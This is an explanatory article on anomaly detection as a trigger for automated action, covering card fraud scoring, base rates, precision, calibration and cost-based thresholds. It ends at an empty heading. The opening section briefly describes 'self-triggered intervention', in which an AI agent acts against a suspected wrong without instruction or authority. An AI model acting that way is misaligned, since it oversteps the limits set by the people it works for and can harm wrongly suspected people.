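# Anomaly detection as a trigger for consequential automated action

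## What is anomaly detection, and how does it come to trigger an action?

Anomaly detection means finding cases that depart from a learned or stated description of normal behaviour. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality", and trace the first formal definitions to the nineteenth century. Engineers use these methods to find faulty parts, doctors to find disease, and astronomers to find objects worth studying further. In these uses, a person can examine the anomaly before anyone acts on it. Other systems act on anomalies automatically, affecting someone's money, account or liberty.

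Banks decline payments and freeze accounts that look fraudulent. Government agencies stop benefits when a claimant's records are inconsistent. Online platforms and AI companies delete content and close accounts. Security software locks out users and disconnects machines from the network. Cameras and monitoring tools alert the police to a suspected weapon or threat. A newer possibility is self-triggered intervention, in which an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with tools such as email) acts against a suspected wrong without instruction or authority.

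The card payment is the easiest of these to follow and by far the most common. *PersonaAgent* (2026), a paper on Visa's fraud detectors, reports 329 billion Visa-branded payments and cash withdrawals in the 2025 fiscal year.

### One card payment, step by step

Suppose a woman in Lyon who mostly buys groceries and petrol near home orders a €900 camera late one evening from a foreign shop she has never used. Before she sees a confirmation, the shop's payment processor and the card network may each score the order, and the bank that issued her card decides whether to approve it.

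Anomaly detection starts with data. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a European retail bank whose software checks about 4.2 million card payments a day and has 200 milliseconds for each. The software turns every payment into 87 numbers. Some describe the payment itself (amount, currency, type of shop), its distance from the cardholder's home region, and the device. Others cover the number and total value of the card's payments in the past hour, day and week, and how those totals compare with the cardholder's history. Visa's *Risk Essentials* advertises more than 500 attributes per transaction, which its system evaluates in about a millisecond.

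That comparison needs a baseline, a picture of normal behaviour. Visa draws on up to two years of account history. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, observed that a person's cumulative card spending rises in close to a straight line, so a sudden steepening stands out. They also noticed that some people keep one card for petrol and another for the supermarket, which makes the same purchase odd on one card and ordinary on the other. A new card has no history, so the software uses a baseline from similar customers. A baseline can also become outdated, for example if the woman in Lyon moves to Lisbon. Statisticians call this distribution shift, a change in the data between the time someone set the baseline and the time the system uses it.

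The next step is to measure how far a case departs from normal. In the notation of Ruff and colleagues, p⁺(x) is the probability density of normal behaviour, and a case x is an anomaly if p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where τ is some small cut-off. Suppose the woman's weekly spending follows a bell curve with a mean of €200 and a standard deviation of €40. About 95% of her weeks then fall between €122 and €278, so a detector that flags everything outside that range will flag two or three weeks a year even if nobody ever steals her card. Better detectors account for context such as the date, so they don't flag a €400 week before Christmas. They also look at groups of payments. Each payment in a run of small electrical purchases may look normal, but Bolton and Hand list the pattern as suspicious because thieves can easily resell such goods.

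The result is an anomaly score, a number for how far a case departs from the baseline. It is not a probability of wrongdoing. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) explains that such a score is usually required only to rank less likely cases above more likely ones, so an 80 from one detector and an 80 from another need not mean the same thing. The paper converts scores into p-values, which makes detectors comparable. But a p-value still describes how rare such a week is among honest weeks. The bank wants to know how often such a week is a theft, which requires a record of how past cases turned out. Some products do give a probability. In *Account fraud prevention*, a guide from the payment company Stripe for platforms that host other sellers, a score of 90 or more for a seller's account means a probability of loss above 90%.

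The system raises an alert when a case's score crosses a set threshold. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes a scale from 0 to 99, on which a payment counts as elevated risk from 65 and as high risk from 75. An alert does not necessarily affect the cardholder. *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on card fraud investigations, describes the older arrangement, in which an analyst receives the alert and gathers evidence, and the finding feeds back into the bank's rules and models.

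A trigger is an alert that leads to an action without a fresh human decision. For example, Stripe by default blocks high-risk payments before they reach the card network. A layer of rules behind the model usually connects the alert to the action. *ARMS* (2020) describes rules that accept, alert or decline, with priorities for payments that set off several rules at once. Shops that use Stripe can write their own rules in the form "{action} if {attribute} {operator} {value}", according to Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*. One of its examples requests an extra identity check whenever the risk level is not normal and the amount exceeds $25. Such checks allow a graduated response, which is a range of actions from mild and reversible to severe, matched to the strength of the evidence. The camera order might go through, go through with a note for staff to review it, wait for the identity check,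 or fail.

People review card payments late, if at all. According to *Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection* (2021), staff and messaging systems process card alerts after the system has approved or declined the payment, whereas for a wire transfer they may have until the end of the business day or later. Newer designs use a language model where there is time for it. In *SR-Fraud* (2026), conventional models and rules quickly screen every payment, and a language-model agent reviews only the high-risk or ambiguous ones.

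Changing a setting can be enough to turn an alert into a trigger for action. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes software that detects intrusions from software that also tries to stop them, and notes that administrators can usually turn the prevention features off. Stripe similarly lets shops set a rule's traffic allocation to 0%, so that it runs in "shadow" and reports what it would have done to each payment without customers noticing.

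### The four outcomes

Whatever the system does next, the alert is either right or wrong, and so is its absence.

| | Fraud | No fraud |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | True positive: the bank stops a thief | False positive: the bank suspects its own customer |
| **No alert** | False negative: the theft goes through | True negative: the payment goes through, as it should |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are what the detector is looking for. At the European bank, it is about 0.08%, or some 3,400 fraudulent payments a day. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of real cases that raise an alert, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that do. Precision is the share of alerts that are right. People often confuse precision with the false positive rate, but when fraud is this rare, a detector that flags only one honest payment in a hundred will still be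 wrong in most of its alerts.

Moving the threshold to reduce false positives increases missed detections, and vice versa. The NIST guide reports that many organisations accept more false positives to miss fewer attacks, which gives analysts more work sorting good alerts from bad. When an alert triggers an action without an analyst's review, the people wrongly flagged bear the consequences of false positives.

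The table is also hard to fill in because the system's own actions hide some of the outcomes, a problem known as selective labels. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) points out that an alert both starts an investigation and produces the label, the verdict of fraud or not fraud from which the system later learns. A payment that raises no alert may get its label only if the cardholder complains. If a payment is blocked, nobody finds out whether the cardholder would have disputed it. Banks partly address this by having analysts review a random sample of payments whatever their score. Stripe alters the reported score for a small subset of payments, which lets it estimate its false positive rate.

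### Three kinds of detector

An anomaly detector in the strict sense compares a case with a baseline and needs no examples of wrongdoing. In an example from the NIST guide, web traffic averages 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours, and the software alerts an administrator when the share rises well above that. Such a detector can catch a previously unseen attack, but it will also flag a large file transfer that maintenance staff run once a month if none occurred during the training period. Sometimes people set the baseline themselves instead of having software learn it. If usernames may have at most 20 characters, a 1,000-character username is suspicious on any machine, even without any past data.

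A matcher checks for a known fingerprint, signature or watchlist entry. One signature in the NIST guide is an email attachment named "freepics.exe". The match is exact and easy to explain, but an attacker can avoid it by renaming the file "freepics2.exe". A matcher also repeats any mistake in its list. When a shop refunds a Stripe payment and marks it as fraudulent, the customer's email address and card fingerprint go onto the block list, and later payments that use either one will match even if the shop was wrong.

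A classifier learns from labelled cases which features distinguish fraudulent cases from genuine ones. Bolton and Hand write that this requires examples of both classes and confidence that the labels are true. A fraud that nobody noticed is labelled as a genuine payment. The method also finds only kinds of fraud that have happened before.

Real systems mix all three, and people commonly call the whole mixture anomaly detection. The European bank's model is a classifier, but many of its inputs are departures from a cardholder's baseline. Stripe's rules can combine a model's score with a list. An alert proves different things depending on which method produced it, though the failed payment looks the same to the customer in each case. If the camera order fails because it is unlike the woman's past spending, she can explain that she is taking up photography. If it fails because her email address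 is on a block list, the question is who put it there and why. If it fails because a classifier found that it resembles past frauds, there may be little she can say, since she knows nothing about those cases and the bank may be unable to name the feature that counted against her.

### Denning's premise

Dorothy Denning's 1987 intrusion-detection model introduced the idea of detecting misuse through unusual behaviour to computer security. The model built statistical profiles of expected behaviour from audit records, the logs of what users and programs do on a machine, and treated departures from those profiles as possible intrusions. Denning argued that breaking into a system involves using it abnormally, so "security violations could be detected from abnormal patterns of system usage".

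Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, quote that sentence and object to how later researchers used it. Denning's premise was that attacks are unusual, but much of the field went on to assume that unusual activity is an attack. The second claim does not follow from the first, because even if every card thief shops strangely, most strange shoppers may not be thieves. Gates and Taylor allow that the premise was perhaps correct in 1987, when the worry was intrusion on a single computer, but they doubt that it holds on networks, where ordinary traffic varies enormously and attackers can hide in it. They add that "malicious" depends on local policy, since a military site may treat file sharing as an offence that a university would ignore. This is one reason to ask who decides what counts as normal.

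### From unusual to harmful, and from harmful to "act now"

Every trigger rests on two inferences, and Gates and Taylor describe a gap in the one from "unusual" to "probably harmful". Whether that inference holds is a question of fact, and depends on how common the harm is and how many innocent explanations there are for the same oddity. Bolton and Hand wrote that statistical analysis alone can seldom establish fraud, and that it should be used to single out cases for closer investigation.

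The other inference is from "probably harmful" to "act now". Besides the facts about the payment, it depends on what harm a delay would do, whether a milder step would be enough, and how bad a mistake would be. A €4 payment that is almost certainly fraudulent may call for only an identity check, while an hour's hold could be sensible for a transfer of someone's life savings that is only mildly suspicious.

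*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) builds its method on keeping the two apart. It uses a fraud score only to propose groups of payments for automatic handling, and requires recent audit evidence to authorise that handling. The paper also remarks that financial institutions rarely turn a score into a decision through a single threshold. The European bank fits that description, since it blocks a suspicious payment or sends it to an analyst depending on the model's margin of confidence and the sum involved. Where a system does block payments automatically at a single threshold, one number chosen in advance for everyone replaces both inferences.

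### What makes an action consequential

A consequential action is one that deprives the person affected of money, access, reputation, liberty or safety. Its seriousness depends partly on the severity of the harm. Having a card declined when buying a camera is a nuisance, while having it declined at a pharmacy counter can be much worse. Reversibility matters as much, since a bank can release frozen money but nobody can fully undo an arrest. The speed of repair also matters. An account freeze that ends within an hour is easily forgotten, but one that lasts through the day rent is due may not be. Even a small error can be hard to repair. If Stripe blocks a genuine customer, the shop can put the customer on an allow list, but that does not retry the payment, so the customer has to order again.

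The fourth feature is who pays for an error. Stripe holds the shop responsible for fraudulent payments it accepts, unless the customer has passed the extra identity check, when liability typically moves to the bank that issued the card. Neither arrangement compensates a customer whose honest payment the software refused. Shops and banks still have a commercial reason to care about that customer, and Bolton and Hand warned that treating an innocent person as a suspect damages customer relations. The customer may buy elsewhere, whereas someone whose benefit has stopped cannot take the claim to another agency.

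## How often is an alert wrong when the thing it looks for is rare?

The rarer the thing a detector looks for, the larger the share of its alerts that are wrong. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 card payments a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is fraudulent, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The 1,000 fraudulent payments set off 900 alerts, and the 999,000 legitimate ones set off 9,990. Of the day's 10,890 alerts, 900 are correct, a precision of about 8%.

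### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the answer for any set of rates. Write F for fraud and A for an alert. The share of all payments that are fraudulent and set off an alert is P(F) × P(A | F), the base rate times the true positive rate. The share that are honest and set off an alert anyway is P(not F) × P(A | not F), the proportion of honest payments times the false positive rate. Precision, written P(F | A), is the fraudulent share divided by the total:

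P(F | A) = P(F) × P(A | F) ÷ [P(F) × P(A | F) + P(not F) × P(A | not F)]

For the bank, that is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 0.083.

The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the alert, the odds of fraud are 1 to 999. An alert multiplies these odds by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, which is 90 here, giving 90 to 999, or roughly 1 to 11. The alert is strong evidence, since it makes fraud about 80 times as likely as before, but fraud was so rare to begin with that its probability is still only about 8%.

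Catching all the fraud at the same false positive rate would raise precision only to 9%. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would help much more, cutting wrong alerts from 9,990 to 999 and raising precision to about 47%. The table gives the precision for other combinations, with a true positive rate of 90% throughout.

| Base rate | False positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
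| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 2 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 15% | 64% |

Published fraud rates suggest that 1 in 1,000 is realistic for card payments. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade body, puts card fraud at 0.057% of card spending in 2025. ECB figures for the European Economic Area (the EU plus three neighbours) put it at 0.033% in 2024. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) gives a rate of about 0.01% for Cyprus, measured by number of payments rather than value. All of these rates leave out the fraud that banks stopped, which a detector also has to deal with. British card fraud cost £594.9 million in 2025, and banks blocked another £1.33 billion, so attempted fraud was about 0.18% of card spending, more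 than three times the published rate.

Fraud alerts are harder to get right for bank transfers, which have a fraud rate of 0.001% by value, according to the ECB. If 1 transfer in 100,000 were fraudulent, a bank's detector would need a false positive rate slightly below 1 in 100,000 for half of its alerts to be right.

### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson applied this arithmetic to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and extended the work in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is people's habit of ignoring the base rate when they judge such probabilities. In the 1999 paper, Axelsson also noted that researchers in 1988 had hoped for detectors that could be trusted to respond to intrusions unsupervised, and that much work remained to reach that goal.

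Axelsson imagined a small site whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day leave traces in about 10 records each, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a third of its alarms are wrong. If it catches a more realistic 70% of intrusions, 42% are wrong. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and counting each group of 10 records as one event, the site's single security officer gets about 100 false alarms a day for at most two real ones. About 98% of alarms are then wrong, and Axelsson expected people to have stopped caring about them by that point.

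Based on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, Axelsson thought that a device whose alerts were wrong even 50% of the time would be wrong far too often, because most operators would already have lost faith in it. In published tests of the time, every anomaly detector had a false positive rate at least ten times higher than Axelsson's requirement, though some other detectors, including the best one in a large trial for the US defence research agency DARPA, came close to meeting it.

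The base rate was Axelsson's own estimate, as Axelsson acknowledges, and it depends heavily on the unit counted. Two intrusions a day account for 20 records in a million, but they also occur among only a couple of dozen users. A system that judged each user once a day could therefore face a base rate of several percent. But it would have to wait until the end of the day, and its false positive rate might well be higher too, because each judgement would draw on thousands of records, any of which could look odd. Anyone who quotes a false positive rate should say whether it is per record, payment, person or day.

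### Does it hold for today's systems?

The best field data come from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine security staff faced between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. About 0.01% were connected to a successful attack, far below Axelsson's 2%. Despite this volume of alerts, network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in that period.

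The other 99.99% of alerts were not all mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that at least 27% of the alerts were about real attacks that failed. Another 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the software correctly matched a rule but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, who surveyed and interviewed security staff, found that practitioners attribute most of their so-called false positives to benign triggers. Precision therefore depends on the action that follows. A failed attack is a good reason to block the sender's address, which the centre has done automatically for some alerts since 2020, but a poor reason to shut down the server that withstood it. At least 27% of these alerts could count as right if the action is blocking an address, but perhaps only 0.01% if it is shutting down a server. Yang and colleagues also stress that the centre is unusual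 because its open network accepts connections from researchers anywhere, which makes legitimate visitors hard to tell from attackers.

Recent detectors often combine a high true positive rate with a false positive rate that is still much too high. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) describes a neural-network detector that finds about 98.8% of attacks and flags about 2% of harmless traffic, compared with 5.5% for an older method. That cuts false alerts from about 2,750 an hour to 1,000, which helps the people reading them, but 2% is still 2,000 times the rate that Axelsson asked for. At Axelsson's base rate, about one alert in 1,000 would be right.

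Two papers treat the problem as unsolved. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls the base rate a main cause of alert fatigue, in which overloaded analysts start to miss real attacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes the noise as structural, not the result of badly written rules. Both rely on the same 0.01% measurement, so they add little independent evidence.

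At least one study, though, has reported strikingly few false positives. Roelofs et al. (2024) combined many weak signals from the alert data of a company with more than 50,000 employees, and their model found all 592 attacks with only 2 false positives. That count would presumably exclude any attack that set off no alerts, and the result comes from a single company. Still, it is consistent with Bayes' rule, which determines how low the false positive rate must be. Whether a detector can reach that rate is an empirical question. Axelsson made a similar point in 2000, writing that it would take as much work to prove that detectors could not meet the standard as to prove that they could.

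### The view from one customer

Precision describes the alerts a bank sees, but a customer cares how often the bank will wrongly stop her. If an honest customer makes 600 payments a year and the bank uses the better detector, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance that all her payments pass without an alert is 0.999^600, or about 55%. She therefore has about a 45% chance of at least one false alert within the year. With the 1% detector, at least one is almost certain, and she would get six on average.

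That 45% is close to the detector's 47% precision only by coincidence. Precision changes with how common fraud is, whereas her risk depends on the false positive rate and on how many times the system checks her. The same is true of any system that checks many ordinary cases, including an AI agent that reads a company's email for signs of wrongdoing.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that false alerts fall at random. A detector that compares payments with a baseline will keep flagging people whose habits are irregular, such as those who travel a lot or whose income is uneven. If a tenth of customers received all the false alerts, they would each get six a year, though the average across all customers would still be 0.6. The overall false positive rate would not show this concentration.

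### Why "99% accurate" and ROC curves mislead

Axelsson uses a medical test to show how an accuracy figure can mislead. The test is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, but if 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

For card fraud, a useless detector can even have higher accuracy than a useful one. The bank's first detector classifies 98.99% of payments correctly, while a program that never raises an alert classifies 99.9% correctly, because 99.9% of payments are honest.

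Researchers therefore often use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector, and equals the chance that a random fraudulent payment gets a higher score than a random honest one. This area does not depend on the base rate. On this plot, the bank's two detectors would both be near the top left corner, less than one hundredth of the plot's width apart, although one has a precision of 8% and the other 47%.

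A precision-recall curve plots precision against the true positive rate instead, so the two detectors would be far apart on it. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) illustrates the difference with two sets of 20 cases, one with 10 positives and the other with 5. A classifier with a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4 has an accuracy of 0.6 on both sets, but its precision is 0.6 on the balanced set and 0.33 on the set with 5 positives.

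This advice has become standard, and two papers argue that people have taken it too far. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, point out that the ROC curve depends only on the detector, while precision also depends on the share of positive cases in the dataset. In their simulations, the same point on a ROC curve had a precision of 0.87 when a tenth of the cases were positive and 0.39 when a hundredth were. This should worry anyone buying a detector, because precision in a test can be much higher than in use. The bank's first detector would have a precision of 91% in a test where a tenth of the payments were fraudulent, but only 8% in use.

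*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the area under the precision-recall curve gives extra credit for correcting mistakes among high-scoring cases. These cases tend to come from groups where the thing sought is more common, which raises a question of fairness. In simulations of two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing models by that area improved results much more for the 5% group, and in one version of the experiment made them worse for the 1% group. On four real datasets, the pattern was clear only where the groups' base rates differed widely.

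Both objections are right, but neither makes the ROC curve a good guide to how a trigger will perform, because a trigger runs at one threshold on one population. The useful figures are the true and false positive rates at that threshold, the base rate where the system will operate, and the resulting precision, ideally for each group of people the system affects.

### Raising the precision

A second test can greatly raise precision if its errors are independent of the detector's. Suppose the bank runs its 10,890 flagged payments through another check that also catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. It flags 810 of the 900 frauds and about 100 of the 9,990 honest payments, which raises precision from 8% to about 89%. Each alert multiplies the odds of fraud by 90. But the two checks together catch only 81% of the fraud, compared with 90% for the detector alone.

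The gain from a second check depends on the two models making independent errors. If both learned from the same payment history, an honest payment wrongly flagged by one will probably be flagged by the other. Suppose the second check is certain to flag half of the wrongly flagged payments again, and flags the rest at its usual rate for honest payments. About 5,000 false alerts remain, and precision rises only to 14%. If additional models repeat all of the first one's errors, precision stays at 8% no matter how many agree.

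Asking the cardholder about a payment adds information that the payment record lacks, so it comes much closer to an independent test. It is weaker against thieves who prepare for it. UK Finance reports that criminals increasingly trick victims into handing over the one-time passcodes that banks send to confirm a payment. The same skilled criminals can then get past both the detector and the passcode.

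Another way to raise precision is to look only where the harm is more common. The *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), from the EU's banking regulator and its central bank, found card fraud about 17 times as high when the payee was outside the European Economic Area. If the base rate in the bank's example were 17 times as high, the same detector would have a precision of about 61%. In security, *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) similarly cites research that blames analysts' needless workload on rules that are not specific enough.

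Narrowing makes the bank miss fraud outside the chosen group, although a well-chosen group limits how much it misses. Remote purchases with stolen card details made up 85% of the card fraud cases that UK Finance counted in 2025. Honest people inside the group also receive all the false alerts. Ordering from a foreign shop may make an honest payment look unusual, so the false positive rate could rise along with the base rate.

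The bank can also wait for more signals before it acts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper in an operations research journal, addresses the same dilemma as Axelsson. Acting on every signal is costly because most are false, but ignoring them makes the detector pointless. The paper calculates how long to wait before acting on a signal. The optimal policy is hard to apply in practice, so the paper also offers a simpler "myopic" policy. In simulations, this did better than common rules such as the m-strike policy, which acts after a fixed number of alerts. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) also considers adjusting the detector itself and compares the cost of doing so with the cost of waiting.

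Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested how much it helps to score an alert higher when other alerts occur on the same machine at about the same time. A crashing PDF reader, a newly created user and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but together within a day they suggest an infection. In the dataset where attacks were rarest, there were 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones. The top-scoring tenth of the list contained 43 of the 44 true alerts, so its precision was about 5%, ten times that of the whole list. This is very useful to an analyst who has a day to read those alerts, but the precision is far too low to justify shutting down machines automatically.

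On average across eight datasets, counting how many different rules had fired ranked alerts better than counting alerts. Uetz and colleagues attribute this to harmless misconfigurations, which can set off the same rule hundreds of times but seldom set off several rules. Repeated alerts from one rule can therefore all share the same error. Ranking alerts by rarity alone was unreliable. It worked almost perfectly in the dataset where attacks were rarest but did worse than chance in the next rarest, which is a bad sign for any trigger that relies only on unusualness.

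The best version of the scoring uses alerts from both before and after the one being scored, so it needs a delay of, say, half an hour, which also gives the attacker time. When Uetz and colleagues allowed it to use only earlier alerts, the average area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.75. A bank with 200 milliseconds to decide on a card payment is also limited to earlier activity, such as what the card did in the past hour.

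Low precision can be acceptable when the action does little harm. If the bank's first detector only sent a text message asking customers to confirm, it would send about twelve messages for each fraud it caught, which many customers would tolerate. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security incidents, weights recall nine times as heavily as precision, on the grounds that a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but does no direct security harm. That reasoning fails if an alert automatically disconnects a hospital's server, because a false alarm can then do direct harm.

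## When is an alert strong enough to act on automatically?

An automatic action makes sense when doing nothing would, on average, cost more. Suppose a bank's software puts the probability that a payment is fraudulent at p. Write C_F for the cost of acting on an honest payment, and C_M for the cost of a miss, a fraud that goes through. Acting does harm only if the payment is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Letting the payment through does harm only if it is fraudulent, so that costs p × C_M on average. The two are equal when

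p = C_F ÷ (C_F + C_M)

Above this break-even probability, the bank should act.

If a missed fraud costs £500 and holding a payment for a day costs an honest customer £100 in trouble, a hold is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 100 ÷ 600, or about 17%. If freezing the whole account costs an honest customer £1,500, because rent and bills go unpaid, a freeze is worthwhile only above 1,500 ÷ 2,000, or 75%. The bank's first detector in the last section has a precision of 8%, so its alerts are too weak for either. The better detector has a precision of 47%, so its alerts justify a hold but not a freeze.

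Precision is an average over all alerts, though, and the rule applies to each payment separately. If half of the better detector's alerts have an 85% chance of being fraud and the other half have a 9% chance, the average is still 47%, but the bank should hold only the payments with an 85% chance.

The formula also assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If a hold saves only £300 of the £500 because the thief has already moved some of the money, the break-even rises to 100 ÷ 400, or 25%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general version that includes the costs and benefits of correct decisions. It also notes that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

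Choosing the threshold that produces the fewest total errors treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad (C_F = C_M), which means acting whenever the probability of a real anomaly is above 50%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff et al., 2025) points out that in criminal sentencing, this equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally, was the most common measure at two of them, including FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability.

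Often nobody knows exactly how bad each kind of mistake would be, so it helps to try a range of estimates. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same formula to donated kidneys, where software decides whether to keep a kidney in the usual order of allocation or send it out of order. It varies the harm of wrongly sending a kidney out of order from 0.1 to 9 times the harm of wrongly keeping it in order, which moves the break-even probability from 91% to 10%. The main results use a ratio of 0.5, so the software keeps to the usual order only if the probability that this is right is at least two-thirds. More data on kidneys would improve the probability estimates, but somebody would still have to choose the ratio.

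### Graduated response

Milder actions need less evidence. The table below applies the formula to seven responses, assuming a miss always costs £500. The costs to an innocent customer are invented, and a real bank would have to estimate them.

| Response | Cost to an innocent customer | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Log the payment for later study | Almost nothing | Almost 0% |
| Ask the customer to confirm | £1 | 0.2% |
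| Delay the payment for an hour | £10 | 2% |
| Hold it for a day | £100 | 17% |
| Freeze the account | £1,500 | 75% |
| Terminate the account | £5,000 | 91% |
| Report the customer to the police | £20,000 | 98% |

Each figure compares a response with doing nothing, which is rarely the right comparison. If a hold would already save the £500, also freezing the account is worthwhile only if it prevents further losses. If the freeze would stop later thefts worth £350 but cost an honest customer £1,400 more than the hold, it beats the hold only when the probability of theft is above 1,400 ÷ (1,400 + 350), or 80%. A police report isn't needed to save the £500, because the bank can stop the payment without one. The case for a report depends on the later crimes it might prevent and how likely those are.

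A cheap identity check raises the probability of fraud at which a bank should hold a payment immediately. Suppose the check costs each honest customer £2 in effort, and the bank holds the payments of anyone who fails it, which includes 90% of thieves and 2% of honest customers. Counting the mistaken holds, the check costs an honest customer £4 on average, and a fraud still costs £50 on average because some thieves pass. The check is better than doing nothing once the probability of fraud passes about 0.9%, and an immediate hold is better than the check only above about 66%. Without the check, an immediate hold would be justified from about 17%.

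Doctors have reasoned this way for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test first if it is in between. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

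When the automated action is severe, small errors in the probability matter a lot. If the software gives each customer in a group a 98% probability of being a fraudster, but only 90% of them are, a bank that reports the whole group to the police will report five times as many innocent people as it expects.

### Turning a score into a probability

An anomaly score is not a probability, so it has to be calibrated before it can go into the formula. Once it is calibrated, about 20% of the payments rated at 20% turn out to be fraudulent. Flores and colleagues show that the best threshold for a calibrated model is the relative cost of the two errors, as above.

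The simplest method is to count how many past payments with similar scores were fraudulent. Suppose the bank looks up 1,000 past payments that scored between 80 and 84 out of 99 and finds that 120 were fraudulent. A new payment in that range then has about a 12% chance of being fraudulent, which is too low for a hold even though the score looks high.

The word "calibration" can mislead here. The software library in *Merlion* (2021) calibrates anomaly scores by converting them to a standard bell-curve scale, which, like a p-value, measures only how rare a reading is. Other detectors, such as those in *Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026), a paper on finding anomalies in computer logs, convert their raw output to a number between 0 and 1 and use it as the confidence that an entry is anomalous. Only past outcomes can show whether nine in ten entries scored 0.9 are in fact anomalous. Elkan notes that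 naive Bayes, a common type of classifier, tends to rank cases in the right order but give probabilities far too close to 0 or 1, and proposes finding by experiment which score corresponds to the threshold the operator wants.

A classifier can also overstate the probability of fraud because developers often train it on data with far more fraud than real life contains. Suppose the training data has equal numbers of honest and fraudulent payments, and the classifier gives a new payment a 90% chance of being fraud, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the real base rate of fraud is 1 in 1,000, Elkan's correction turns those odds into 9 to 999, a probability of 0.9%. The correction works only if nothing except the base rate has changed, so fraudulent payments must still look the way they did in training.

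Selective labels also make calibration harder. A bank that blocks every payment scoring above 75 can count the frauds among them only if it lets a few through at random and accepts the losses.

When several detectors score the same case, their scores need to be converted together into a single probability. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), which covers threat scores in computer security, proposes a method for this and warns against adding or multiplying the scores.

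### When someone else pays for the mistake

The formula gives the right answer only if C_F includes everyone's costs. Elkan's example shows how a bank might leave some out. Refusing a legitimate card payment costs the bank $20, because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, because that may prevent further fraud. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. For a $900 camera, the bank should refuse whenever the probability of fraud exceeds about 4%. About 24 of every 25 customers at that threshold are honest. If refusing a legitimate payment also cost the customer $200, and the bank counted that, the threshold would be about 21%.

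The gap widens as the action gets harsher. Suppose the freeze costs an honest customer £1,500, but the bank bears only £20 of that, the price of a call to its helpline. The bank will then freeze accounts when the probability of fraud reaches about 4%, instead of 75%. At 4%, freezing 100 accounts stops about four frauds worth £2,000 in total and costs the 96 honest customers £144,000 between them. The bank is still minimising its own costs. An operator that doesn't bear C_M will instead act too late, which is a risk when the customer bears the loss from a scam. Law can shift either cost, as the rules on payment holds do.

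Workload also distorts thresholds. The *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) observes that when a detector only ranks cases, an analyst has to decide where to stop reading, and that choice may be opaque and driven by operational convenience. A team that can read 200 alerts a day can sensibly set the threshold so that 200 payments cross it each day. But if the same threshold later triggers automatic freezes, the number of accounts frozen will depend on how many alerts the team could read.

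### What waiting buys

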